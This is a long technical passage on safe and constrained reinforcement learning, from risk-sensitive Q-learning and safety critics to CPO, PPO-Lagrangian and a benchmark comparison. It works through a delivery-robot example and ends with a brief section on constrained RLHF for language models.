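Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, gave danger a table of its own. Their motivating case is a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure gets too high. The return is the plant's yield, and they thought it inappropriate to fold the cost of an explosion into it when people could die. They mark such conditions as error states and define the risk of a state s under a policy π as

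ρ(s) = P(the agent ever enters an error state, starting from s and following π)

An error state ends the episode. If failure carries a cost of 1, the total cost of an episode is therefore either 0 or 1, and its expected value is exactly the probability of failure. A limit on expected cost usually controls only an average, but here it controls the probability itself. And because the risk is an expected sum, temporal differences can learn it:

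Q̄(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q̄(s, a) + α[c + Q̄(s′, a*)]

Here c is the cost, and a* is the action the agent currently prefers in the next state. The agent prefers the action with the highest ξQ − Q̄, where Q is the ordinary value and ξ is a weight. Risk is not discounted.

The weight ξ is the reciprocal of the Lagrange multiplier, so the delivery robot's two routes, which tied at λ = 10, tie at ξ = 0.1. Training starts with ξ = 0, where the agent ignores rewards and looks for the least risky policy. If that policy exceeds the permitted risk ω, the agent has found no way to satisfy the limit. Otherwise the algorithm raises ξ in steps, relearning each time, until the risk exceeds ω.

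For the short route, the methods so far arrive at these numbers:

| Method | Fall rate 0.1 | Fall rate 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 9 | 9.99 |
| Neuneier and Mihatsch, κ = 0.5 | 7.5 | 9.97 |
| Heger, after one fall | 0 | 0 |
| Geibel and Wysotzki | 9, with risk 0.1 | 9.99, with risk 0.001 |

Geibel and Wysotzki considered only deterministic policies, for efficiency and because such policies are more predictable, but they acknowledged that the best policy under a constraint is generally random. With a limit of 0.05, their robot would always take the long route and earn 8, whereas the best random policy would earn 8.5.

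They also found that learning may oscillate when rewards are discounted but risk is not, because the two tables then cover different time horizons. Discounting both equally prevents this in a finite problem, but it understates the risk. With γ = 0.9, an error ten steps away gets only 35% of its full weight. They suggested learning with the discounted risk while checking the limit against the undiscounted risk.

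#### Why low variance doesn't mean low risk

Geibel and Wysotzki's first test used a six-by-six grid with 11 error squares along the left and bottom edges. One goal was near the bottom-left corner and the other was in the top-right corner. Each move went in a wrong direction with probability 0.21. Reaching a goal gave a reward of 1. Entering an error square carried no penalty, but the agent could no longer reach a goal. The discount factor was 0.9, and the risk had to stay below 0.13 from every starting square.

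The policy with the highest value averaged 0.46 over the starting squares but broke the limit on two of them. The least risky policy met the limit everywhere but averaged less, 0.442, partly because from some squares it sends the agent to the farther of the two goals. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy between these two that also met the limit everywhere. In this grid, the limit could therefore be met everywhere while lowering the average value by no more than about 4%.

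Neither of the older ideas of risk, worst-case return or variance, would have led to that policy. The worst case is the same under every policy, because the agent can always slip into an error square and earn nothing. Geibel and Wysotzki found that a policy heading for the error squares as fast as possible had no higher variance than one heading for the goals. To see why in a simplified version, suppose that success always returns 0.8 and failure always returns 0. If a policy fails with probability q, the variance of its return is 0.64 × q(1 − q), which is 0.0576 whether the policy fails 10% or 90% of the time, and zero if it always fails.

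Their second test shows the same thing in a more realistic problem. A tank collects a random inflow and feeds a distillation column, which works best when the tank's outflow is 0.8. At each of 16 time steps the controller picks one of 21 outflow rates between 0.55 and 1.05, and its return is minus the sum of the squared deviations from 0.8. The tank level starts at 0.4 and must stay between 0.25 and 0.75.

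Geibel and Wysotzki ran Neuneier and Mihatsch's algorithm on this problem with several settings of κ, and it chose a constant outflow of 0.8 at every setting. This outflow always earns the best possible return, so there are no worse-than-expected returns for κ to weight. But with average inflows, it brings the level to 0.74 after four steps, and the random part of the inflow then carries the level over the upper limit about 30% of the time. The reward contained no penalty for leaving the permitted range, so the algorithm could not have learned to avoid this. A designer who uses such a method has to add a penalty for the harm to the reward, and choosing that penalty is difficult.

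Their own algorithm learned to stay within the limits by deviating from 0.8 when necessary. They trained it ten times, tested each policy on 1,000 runs, and compared the results with a schedule that Li, Wendt and colleagues (2002) had computed from a known model of the tank. Smaller numbers are better:

| Controller | Deviation, 20% violations allowed | Deviation, 10% violations allowed |
|---|---|---|
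| Li and colleagues | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, sees the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |
| Learned, fixed schedule | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |

The learner that observed the level did best by a wide margin, but it had information that a fixed schedule can't use. The learned schedule, which is the fair comparison, did better than the computed one under the loose limit and worse under the strict one. On a harder version that also limited the concentrations of two substances, the algorithm's lowest risk was 6.2%. The value and risk estimates in these tests came from neural networks, for which Geibel and Wysotzki could not guarantee convergence or any level of safety in advance.

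### Critics that veto or redirect actions

The deep-learning methods of the early 2020s estimate nearly the same quantity with larger networks and use it differently. Geibel and Wysotzki's risk table helps to decide which policy the agent learns. A safety critic can also intervene while the agent is acting. It typically learns

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

where c is 1 if the action leads to failure and 0 otherwise. The factor 1 − c stops the sum at the first failure, so that without discounting the result is again a probability. The agent compares this number with a threshold before it acts.

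*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) uses the critic to rule out risky actions. The agent trains the critic on a preparatory task in which failures are acceptable. On the real task, it draws only from actions whose estimated failure probability is below the threshold. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) addresses the possibility that the critic is wrong. It adds a training term that raises the estimated failure probability of actions the policy proposes, relative to actions in the data, so that the critic errs towards caution. If the estimate for a proposed action is too high, the agent draws another.

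Vetoing risky actions is not enough when every action's estimated risk is too high. If the delivery robot is already skidding towards the edge, it still needs the best available response. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) provides one by training two policies, a task policy to maximise reward and a recovery policy to minimise the critic's estimate of risk. When the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk exceeds the threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The task policy then trains on the result as if its own proposal had caused it, so it learns where the intervention leads without having to learn how to recover.

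All three methods pair the critic with a policy network, so they are partly policy search, but the decision to intervene depends on a learned value. Lagrangian policy training can also use the same estimate in its penalty. A veto resembles a shield, except that the agent must learn from experience what to block.

The discount factor affects how early the critic blocks a dangerous action. If a fall is certain in 40 steps, the critic's risk estimate is 0.015 with γ = 0.9, which is below a threshold of 0.05, so the action is allowed. With γ = 0.99 the estimate is 0.67. Under heavy discounting, the estimate may not exceed the threshold until it is too late to stop. Geibel and Wysotzki accepted this underestimate to obtain convergence, but it is more serious in a method that has to block actions in time.

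### Storing the closest approach to failure

A failure critic learns nothing from a near miss. If the robot stops a centimetre from the platform's edge, its cost is 0, exactly as if it had stayed in the middle. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the sum of costs with a minimum. The designer supplies a function g(s) that measures the distance to failure, positive in safe states and negative in failed ones. The value of a state is the smallest g that the agent will encounter from there on if it acts as safely as possible:

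V(s) = min[g(s), max V(s′)]

The maximum is over the agent's actions, each of which leads to a single next state s′. The agent can avoid failure indefinitely from s if V(s) is positive, but failure is inevitable if V(s) is negative, even if the agent is still far from the edge. Fisac and colleagues, like Heger, use a minimum where Q-learning uses a sum, but they take it over time, while Heger takes it over possible random outcomes.

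This equation doesn't suit learning as it stands, because it can have many solutions. Take a robot parked 5 metres from the edge, so that its next state is the same as its present one. The equation becomes V = min[5, V], and any value of 5 or less satisfies it. Fisac and colleagues' safety Bellman equation adds a discount factor:

V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min[g(s), max V(s′)]

For the parked robot, the only solution is now 5. If a learner repeats the update, its values will converge from any starting point.

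Discounting has a drawback here too, because it can make an unsafe state appear safe. Suppose that a fast-moving robot will be 3, 2 and 1 metres from the edge at successive steps whatever it does, and will end up 0.4 metres beyond it. The correct value of all these states is −0.4. With γ = 0.9, the equation gives −0.26 at 1 metre, −0.03 at 2 metres and +0.27 at 3 metres, so the robot wrongly counts as safe at 3 metres. With γ = 0.99, the value at 3 metres is −0.33, which has the correct sign. The discount factor therefore has to be close to 1 by the end of training.

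With a correct distance function, the robot can learn how well it stops from each approach to the edge, even if it never goes over. This is a large advantage over waiting for falls. But someone has to supply the distance function, which is easy for the edge of a platform and difficult for a patient's reaction to a drug. The equation also assumes that an action has a single outcome, so it suits braking better than the wet tile, where the same action only sometimes ends in a fall.

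### A bound instead of an estimate

A critic's score of 0.05 is the output of a fitted function, and nothing in the fitting guarantees that the true failure probability is that low. Researchers still treat this as an unsolved problem. Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, complain that existing methods for learning safe policies provide no certificate of correctness, need a great deal of data, or suffer from oscillation and large approximation errors. Their alternative is to learn a barrier function B, which gives each state a non-negative number and satisfies three conditions:

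- B is at most η in the initial state.
- B is at least ν, a larger number, in every unsafe state.
- B rises by at most c per step on average, from any state.

Kushner's 1967 theorem then bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps by (η + cT)/ν. The bound holds because a quantity that starts low and rises little on average can't often become high. If η = 0.1, ν = 10 and c = 0.01, a delivery of 40 steps reaches an unsafe state with probability at most (0.1 + 0.4)/10 = 0.05.

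The condition on the average rise is the difficult one because the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities. Majumdar and colleagues estimate the average from recorded transitions with a kernel method, which gives more weight to transitions similar to the current one. This turns the search for a barrier into a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. During training, the agent uses the current barrier to identify unsafe actions and replaces them with safe ones.

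In their own comparisons on standard simulated control tasks, they report higher rewards and lower safety costs than popular off-policy safe learning algorithms. The bound also depends on the assumption that the unknown dynamics belong to a known family of functions. It improves with exploration, so it is weakest at the start of training.

A limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state can be written as a limit on a sum or average of costs. Majumdar and colleagues go too far when they argue that it can't, and that constrained reinforcement learning therefore doesn't apply. Geibel and Wysotzki had already written the limit in this form by ending the episode at the first error. If the task has to continue after an error, the state can instead include an extra variable that records whether one has already happened. A barrier adds a bound that the agent can check one step at a time.

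### Must a critic see harm before it can predict it?

*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) criticizes Geibel and Wysotzki's method because the agent must visit error states repeatedly to learn their probability, and gives car collisions, helicopter crashes and company bankruptcies as examples of such states. The same objection applies to every critic above that learns from failures, since it becomes accurate only after the harm it was meant to prevent has occurred.

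One response is to start with pessimistic estimates. Suppose the delivery robot's critic has a learning rate of 0.1 and a veto threshold of 0.05. If its estimate for the wet tile starts at 0, the robot crosses freely until its first fall, which raises the estimate to 0.1 and triggers the veto. One fall per hazard may be tolerable for a delivery robot, but it is not for a helicopter. If the estimate starts at 1, the robot must make 29 safe crossings in a row to bring it below the threshold, and at a fall rate of 0.1 only about 5% of robots would do so.

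But the pessimistic robot never makes those crossings, because the critic blocks the first one. In a table, the estimate would stay at 1 forever, whether the tile is wet or dry, so pessimism prevents harm here by preventing learning. A neural network can avoid this because it generalises, so safe steps elsewhere lower its estimate for a tile the robot has never touched. The robot's safety then depends on whether the tiles really are alike, the same assumption that caused trouble when the edge tile sloped.

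*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) takes the idea further with an idealised agent that uses a set of possible world models instead of a critic. The agent maximises expected reward under the worst model in the set, and a single parameter sets how many models it considers. Because such an agent would otherwise avoid exploring, it can defer to a mentor. The paper is motivated by the problem that nobody can list all the bad outcomes in a complex environment in advance. Cost critics share this problem because, however pessimistic they are, they predict only the harms that somebody has given a cost.

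Another reply is to train the critic on existing data before the agent begins its task, as Thananjeyan and colleagues do with recorded transitions that include violations. The objection still holds in a weaker form, because something had to fail to produce the records. But the failures can be staged at low speed or taken from accidents that have already happened, and one set of records can serve many robots. For the wet tile, the 38 falls needed for a reasonable estimate would have to happen only once, rather than again for every new robot.

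Pretraining, as in Srinivasan and colleagues' method, lets the failures happen in a simulator or an easier task. It works to the extent that the dangers there match those in the target task. If the simulated tile causes a fall on 4% of crossings, a critic with a threshold of 0.05 allows the crossing. If the real rate is 20%, the robot falls four times as often as the threshold permits, and the critic can learn this only from real falls. A designer could set a lower threshold to allow for such differences, but this would block more harmless actions.

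Of these replies, pretraining and offline data look the most useful in practice, because they give the critic examples of harm without requiring the new agent to cause it. The near-miss approach of Fisac and colleagues is better still when someone can specify the distance to failure. All of these replies are consistent with García and Fernández's claim that an agent in a high-risk environment needs knowledge from outside its own experience, because each supplies such knowledge. The objection still applies to an agent whose critic starts from random weights and learns only from that agent's own costs.

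## Constraints on direct policy search and policy gradients

A policy search method may store only the policy's parameters, without the estimates that a value learner keeps and a safety rule can check before each action. Its designer therefore has to control which policies it tries. If the method tests whole policies without using gradients, the designer can choose where the search starts and which candidates it may run. If it adjusts one policy by gradients, the designer can penalize harm or limit the size of each adjustment.

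### Evolution from a safe starting point

An evolutionary method keeps a population of policies. It makes new ones by randomly changing the parameters of good policies (mutation) or by combining the parameters of two (crossover). It then runs each new policy for an episode and keeps those with the highest returns. Because it evaluates policies only by running them, it can detect that a policy crashes a helicopter only after a crash.

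*Learning Autonomous Helicopter Flight with Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Martín H. and de Lope, 2009) describes a method of this kind, developed for a 2008 competition. The method's policies are neural networks that keep a simulated radio-controlled helicopter hovering by setting four continuous commands. According to García and Fernández, the initial population includes networks that copy teachers, and mutation and crossover may change these networks only slightly, so the early offspring fly almost as the teachers do.

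Koppejan and Whiteson, who built the other policy search system in the survey's table, started from a single teacher. This controller, which came with the competition software, hovers badly but never crashes. They evolved two kinds of network with and without the teacher as a starting point, in 100 runs each. Evolution found good policies much sooner when it started from the teacher. A hand-designed network with hidden layers gave the best results of all with this start, but had the worst average without it because a few runs got stuck at very bad policies.

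All that evolution took place in a simulator. In the 2009 competition, every test flight counted towards the score, and the wind changed from one test run to the next. Koppejan and Whiteson's entry had the best score in 19 of 20 test runs but crashed in the other and finished second overall.

Seeding sets the search's starting point but doesn't constrain its later course. Suppose the delivery robot's evolution starts from a teacher that always takes the long route, and that mutation can raise p, the probability of taking the short route, by at most 0.02 per generation. The expected cost then can't exceed the budget of 0.05 in the first 25 generations. But the return keeps rising with p, so evolution keeps selecting robots that take the short route more often, past p = 0.5 and towards 1. The helicopter task largely avoids this problem because a crash ruins the return, so selecting for return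 also selects for safety. Even in that task, there is a problem that García and Fernández point out, which is that exploration after a seeded start can lead to new states in which the agent doesn't know how to act.

### Trying only settings that are probably safe

When a policy has only a few parameters, Bayesian optimisation can predict how well a new parameter setting will perform before trying it. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both an estimate and its uncertainty, to the results of the settings already tried. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation may still choose a setting that causes a crash. SafeOpt, which Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause applied to a real quadrotor in 2016, tries a setting only if the lower end of its predicted performance range is above a safe minimum.

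SafeOpt starts from a controller that is safe but performs poorly. In each round, it works out which settings are safe with high probability. Among these, it identifies settings that might be the best and settings whose results might show that more settings are safe. It tries the one with the most uncertain prediction, then updates the model. The known safe region grows outwards from the first controller.

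A simplified example shows how many deliveries and falls it takes to expand the safe region. Suppose the designer knows that the delivery robot's expected cost changes by at most 0.01 when p changes by 0.1. The robot starts at p = 0.2, where its true expected cost is 0.02. About 750 deliveries, including 15 falls, are enough to show that the cost is at most 0.03. This is 0.02 below the budget, so every p up to 0.4 is safe. At p = 0.4, the robot needs about 5,900 deliveries, including about 236 falls, to show that the cost is at most 0.045. That result extends the safe region only to 0.45.

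SafeOpt's guarantee depends on its assumption about how quickly performance can change between similar settings. If a small change in a controller setting can make a quadrotor unstable, and the model doesn't account for that, the search may try the unstable setting. The method also becomes impractical with many parameters, because the number of settings to cover grows very quickly. A quadrotor controller may have a few parameters, while even the small policy networks in *CRAX* have thousands of weights.

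### Testing a new policy on old data

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh proposed another check in 2015, in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. Their method sets aside some episodes from the policy already in use and uses the rest to find a promising new policy. It then uses the episodes it set aside to estimate how well the new policy would do, and adopts that policy only if it passes a statistical test.

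The test weights each old episode by the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. Suppose the delivery robot's old policy has p = 0.2 and the new one has p = 0.4. Each short delivery gets a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2 and each long delivery gets 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The weighted returns average 0.18 × 2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.75 × 8 = 8.4, which is the new policy's expected return.

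The robot should switch only if it is confident that the new return is above the old policy's 8.2. The weighted returns have a standard deviation of 5.5, so the lower end of a 95% confidence range typically rises above 8.2 after about 2,050 deliveries. By the same calculation, about 2,100 deliveries are enough to show that the new policy's expected cost of 0.04 is below 0.05. The robot falls about 42 times in those deliveries, but those falls would have happened anyway because it is still using the old policy. It can therefore learn that p = 0.4 is acceptable without trying it.

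The weights become a problem in long tasks because the method multiplies one ratio per step. If the new policy makes each action 1.2 times as likely, a 40-step episode gets a weight of about 1,470, and a few such episodes can dominate the estimate. So the method works best when the policy change is small or there is a lot of data. It also can't assess actions that the old policy never takes, however much data there is. For example, a robot that always takes the long route has no data on the wet tile.

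### The Lagrangian loop and its oscillations

Most gradient methods in current comparisons build on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO collects a batch of data with the current policy and reuses it for several updates. For each action in the data, it computes the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. Once this ratio leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε in the direction that improves the objective, moving it further brings no additional gain. The new policy therefore tends to stay close to the one that collected the data.

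PPO-Lagrangian alternates these policy updates with changes to the Lagrange multiplier, λ, usually with the help of a cost critic.

The delivery robot shows why this loop oscillates. Its best permitted policy is p = 0.5, with λ = 10. Suppose training starts at p = 0.5 but with λ = 0. With no penalty, training favors the short route, so p rises, the cost exceeds the budget, and λ rises too. When λ reaches 10, p stops rising, but by then it is well above 0.5. The cost is still over the budget, so λ keeps rising while p falls, and λ reaches 20 by the time p is back at 0.5. The penalty is now too large, making the robot too cautious, and p stays below 0.5 until λ has come down again. With very small steps and exact measurements, p and λ return to their starting values and repeat the cycle forever.

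How far p swings depends on how fast λ changes relative to the policy's parameter θ. In the following table, this relative speed is the step size for λ divided by the step size for θ.

| Speed of λ | Range of p | Highest expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 to 0.96 | 0.096 |
| 50 | 0.21 to 0.79 | 0.079 |
| 500 | 0.39 to 0.61 | 0.061 |

Over a full cycle the average cost is exactly the budget of 0.05, yet the policy is over budget half the time. A faster multiplier reduces the swings but is more sensitive to chance variation in the measured cost. If the robot makes 100 deliveries per update, one extra fall raises the measured cost by 0.01, which moves λ ten times as far at a speed of 500 as at a speed of 50.

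Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if λ starts below its optimal value, the policy will inevitably violate the constraint during training. A designer could start with a very high λ, but this may delay learning, and the optimal value is usually unknown.

Stooke and colleagues treated this as a control engineering problem. The ordinary update makes λ proportional to the sum of all past overruns, which engineers call integral control. Their PID multiplier adds a proportional term, based on the current overrun, and a derivative term, based on how fast the cost is rising. At p = 0.79 the delivery robot is 0.029 over its budget, so a proportional term with a gain of 100 immediately adds 2.9 to λ. The addition disappears as soon as the cost returns to the budget. With this term, each cycle in the example is smaller than the last, and p settles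 at 0.5. The derivative term can raise λ before the cost reaches the budget.

*CRAX* supports this account. In its tests on the easiest versions of eight tasks, the PID multiplier led to less cost above the limit during training than the ordinary multiplier on every task where either method exceeded the limit. The PID gains still need tuning. On one navigation task, lowering the proportional gain from 10 to 1 raised the final cost from 25.1 to 28.3, against a limit of 25.

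### Constrained Policy Optimization

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO; Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel, 2017) predicts a new policy's constraint cost before adopting it, rather than adjusting a penalty weight after a violation.

The prediction uses advantages. The advantage A(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s, minus the expected return from following the current policy there. The cost advantage A_C(s, a) is the same difference for costs. At each update, CPO looks for a new policy π that solves

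maximise E[A(s, a)], subject to C(πₖ) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d and D(π, πₖ) ≤ δ.

Here πₖ is the current policy. The averages take actions from the new policy but states from the current one, because the agent has data only on the states that the current policy visits. The result is a surrogate problem that the agent can solve with the data it has, but it approximates the original problem well only if the new policy visits similar states. The last condition therefore keeps the new policy within a trust region around the current one. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the action probabilities have changed.

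The delivery robot makes one choice per delivery, always in the same state, so the approximation is exact for this robot. Suppose it starts at p = 0.3 and δ is 0.01. If the robot knows the fall rate, CPO raises p to about 0.37, then to 0.43 and then to 0.5, and stops there. It doesn't overshoot because the robot predicts the cost of each new policy before adopting it. If the robot estimated the fall rate from too few crossings, CPO would stop at the wrong value of p.

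In longer tasks, early actions affect which states come later, and the surrogate can be wrong. Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on the resulting violation:

C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

In this formula, ε is the largest expected cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. The bound shows that smaller steps are safer, but it is very loose with typical settings. If δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the new policy may exceed the budget by up to 140. When each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can't be more than 100, so every policy satisfies the bound. Reducing the permitted excess to 1 would require a δ of about 0.0000005, which would make learning extremely slow.

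Sometimes the current policy is so far over the budget that no policy in the trust region satisfies the constraint. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores the return and reduces the cost as much as the trust region allows. If the delivery robot starts at p = 0.8, it needs four recovery steps and one ordinary update to reach p = 0.5. It exceeds the budget until then, but its recovery doesn't depend on a multiplier rising first.

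CPO's exact update requires too much computation for large networks, so the practical algorithm replaces the objective and the constraint with linear approximations. Mestres and colleagues note that this version may violate the constraint during training. Ray and colleagues found that it did in their Safety Gym tests, where the simpler Lagrangian methods enforced the constraint more reliably. CPO did much better in Mestres and colleagues' tests on a small navigation problem.

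### FOCOPS, P3O and CRPO

Later methods keep parts of this design and avoid its expensive calculations. FOCOPS, which Zhang, Vuong and Ross published in 2020, first works out what the best new policy would be if it could set every action probability freely:

π*(a | s) ∝ πₖ(a | s) exp[(A(s, a) − λA_C(s, a))/w]

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and w controls how far the policy moves. FOCOPS then trains the network to match this ideal policy with ordinary gradient steps. It still needs a multiplier and can overshoot. For the delivery robot at p = 0.3, with λ = 0 and w = 1.5, the formula raises p to about 0.45. At λ = 10 it leaves p unchanged, because the penalty on the short route's extra cost cancels its extra return.

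P3O (2022) charges only for the part of the cost that exceeds the budget. For the delivery robot, its objective is

8 + p − κ max(0, 0.1p − 0.05)

If κ is above 10, this objective is highest at exactly p = 0.5, whereas an ordinary Lagrangian with a fixed λ above 10 would push the robot to take the long route every time. P3O therefore only needs a κ that is high enough, not an exact value. But κ may take a while to exceed 10. In *CRAX*, it starts at 0.01 and grows by 10% after each violation. With the delivery robot's rewards and costs, it would need 73 increases, and until then the robot would keep taking the short route more often.

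CRPO (2021) has no multiplier. It takes a step to increase the return if the estimated cost is within the limit, and a step to reduce the cost otherwise. In the delivery robot example, p would rise to 0.5, go slightly over, and then fall back. CRPO should therefore finish close to the limit, sometimes just above it. On the hardest level of four tasks in *CRAX*, its final costs were 25.9, 25.0, 25.2 and 25.3, against the limit of 25.

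### Keeping every intermediate policy within the limit

RL-SGF, the algorithm that Mestres and colleagues propose, aims to return a safe policy whenever training stops. Let V(θ) be the expected cost minus the budget, so that a policy is safe when V(θ) is zero or negative. At each update, the algorithm improves the return as much as it can, subject to a condition on the new parameters y:

αh V(θ) + ∇V(θ)·(y − θ) + ‖y − θ‖²/(2h) ≤ 0

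The middle term is a linear estimate of the change in cost. The last term allows for upward curvature in the cost and grows with the square of the step's length. If the step-size setting h is small enough, the true change in cost can't exceed the sum of these two terms. A step from a safe policy can then use up at most a fraction αh of the remaining margin.

The delivery robot again starts at p = 0.3, with h = 10 and α = 0.05, so αh = 0.5. An ordinary gradient step would raise p to 0.78, well over the budget. RL-SGF raises p to 0.36, then 0.41, then 0.45. Later steps get smaller, and p approaches 0.5 without passing it.

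This assumes that the robot knows V(θ) and its gradient, but in practice it has to estimate both. Mestres and colleagues prove how many episodes are enough for the next policy to be safe with a chosen probability. The number grows rapidly near the limit. For 90% confidence, their formula requires roughly 50,000 deliveries before the robot's first step and nearly 700,000 before its fourth. The robot would fall about 1,500 times in the first 50,000 deliveries, but all of them would count as safe because the average cost of 0.03 is within the budget.

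Mestres and colleagues say their formula may be too cautious. They trained two simulated robots to reach a target among five obstacles. One robot was a point that could move in any direction, and the other had wheels and had to steer. They compared RL-SGF with CPO and with a Lagrangian method run from two starting values of λ. The returns below are averages over the last 100 updates, and values closer to zero are better. The percentages give the share of policies during training that met the limit.

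| Method | Point robot: return | Point robot: safe | Wheeled robot: return | Wheeled robot: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian, λ starts at 0 | −52.99 | 26.68% | −60.54 | 2.17% |
| Lagrangian, λ starts at 4 | −55.53 | 85.37% | −60.66 | 83.28% |
| CPO | −41.33 | 99.88% | −61.52 | 99.72% |
| RL-SGF | −39.95 | 99.96% | −48.01 | 99.83% |

RL-SGF used only 100 episodes per update for the point robot. Even with ten episodes per update, fewer than 0.4% of its policies were unsafe. CPO was almost as safe, so RL-SGF's clearest advantage is its higher return on the wheeled robot. The Lagrangian method did badly from both starting values, but it was tested with only one pair of step sizes and no PID terms.

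"Safe" has a weak meaning in this experiment. Mestres and colleagues designed the cost so that, without discounting, a policy within the limit avoids collisions with probability at least 1 − βT, where T is the episode length and β is a setting they chose. For the point robot, β is 0.01 and T is 50, so this guarantees only that at least half of the episodes are free of collisions. For the wheeled robot, β is 0.05, and the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. The trained policies may collide far less often than these bounds allow, but the percentages in the table don't show whether they do.

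The starting policy also matters. For the point robot, Mestres and colleagues started RL-SGF from a safe policy, built by hand to steer away from the obstacles. They found it difficult to build a useful safe policy for the wheeled robot, so they started from random parameters. RL-SGF and CPO recovered from this unsafe start much faster than the Lagrangian method did.

### A larger comparison

*CRAX*, from June 2026, compares seven safe learning methods and unconstrained PPO on eight simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. In some tasks, a robot has to reach or push things without touching hazards. In others, it has to walk without exceeding a speed limit, rising above a height limit or putting certain feet on the ground. Each method trained for 500 million steps with ten random seeds.

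A method wins a task if its final policy earns the highest reward among those with a cost below the limit of 25. Many results were only slightly over the limit, so the last column below shows how many of the 24 results had a cost of at most 27.

| Method | Wins | Safe (cost below 25) | Cost at most 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 2 | 12% | 3 of 24 |
| PPO, cost subtracted from reward | 1 | 50% | 12 of 24 |
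| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% | 24 of 24 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 1 | 79% | 24 of 24 |
| PPO with Sauté | 1 | 25% | 6 of 24 |
| P3O | 8 | 71% | 21 of 24 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% | 23 of 24 |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% | 21 of 24 |

PPO-Lagrangian was the safest method but won only two of the 24 comparisons, while P3O won the most and was safe in 71% of cases. The percentages overstate the differences in safety. The PID version of PPO-Lagrangian was safe 17 percentage points less often, but its failures were all narrow, with costs between 25.2 and 26.5. Subtracting the cost from the reward with a fixed weight often failed by a wide margin, with costs above 400 on the hardest pushing task, which supports adjusting the weight during training.

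A low cost doesn't always mean that the robot learned to do the task safely. On the hardest version of a task in which a six-legged robot must walk while keeping most of its feet off the ground, five of the methods had costs below 2 and rewards of 0.1 or less. P3O ranked first on that task with a reward of 0.1. FOCOPS was safe at every level of the humanoid speed-limit task, but at the easiest level its reward was 228, compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian. FOCOPS did much better at navigation, where it often had the highest reward.

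Sauté had almost no unsafe episodes in its developers' own test, but it was safe in only a quarter of cases in the *CRAX* benchmark. The benchmark's tuning experiments suggest that the developers' result may depend on settings that don't carry over to other tasks. On three tasks, Sauté had costs of 84 to 102 when its discount factor for the budget was 0.95. At 0.999 it met the limit on all three, but its reward on the two navigation tasks was slightly below zero.

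Ordinary training settings can matter more than the safety method. Reducing PPO's clipping parameter ε from 0.3 to 0.1 on the easiest pushing task raised the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and P3O from between 25 and 34 to about 81. All three then overtook FOCOPS, which doesn't use this setting and scored 50. Those tests used three seeds and 300 million steps, but the change is far larger than many of the winning margins in the main comparison. That comparison used 0.3 throughout, so its ranking partly reflects a setting unrelated to safety.

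The benchmark also measured safety during training for four of the methods at the easiest level. P3O learned fastest on average, but it exceeded the safety limit by the most on every task except one. On the humanoid speed-limit task, its average excess was larger than the limit itself. Every method except FOCOPS exceeded the limit on that task during training, although all four finished below it. P3O's violations are consistent with its penalty, which starts low and grows only after violations, and they make it a poor choice for training on a real robot.

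### Language models

Developers also use policy gradients to train language models, where the policy is the model and an episode is one answer to a prompt. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues asked people to judge separately how helpful and how harmful answers were. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmfulness judgements, then used PPO with a Lagrange multiplier to increase helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit. Harmful answers have positive costs and harmless ones have negative costs, so they can cancel out. For example, one answer with a cost of 3 and three with a cost of −1 average to zero. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues addressed a different weakness in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025). They train the model against a stricter limit, then test it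 on separate data and accept it only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is within the real limit. This test uses the same approach as Thomas and colleagues' test, but it can't correct a cost model that scores harmful answers as harmless.

### Does it matter that networks are hard to read?

García and Fernández called safe exploration almost impossible to build into policy search. They meant the kind used in their own method, where the agent stores the situations it has experienced and asks a teacher for help when a new one is too far from all of them. A policy network has no such list. It produces an action in every state, and its weights alone don't show which states are unlike any in its training.

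The gradient methods above don't need to inspect the weights. They run the policy, measure its cost and restrict how much its behaviour can change in one update. In Mestres and colleagues' tests, CPO and RL-SGF kept more than 99% of their intermediate policies within the cost limit without any record of which states the network had been trained on. So the claim is wrong if safe exploration means keeping each policy's average cost within a set limit.

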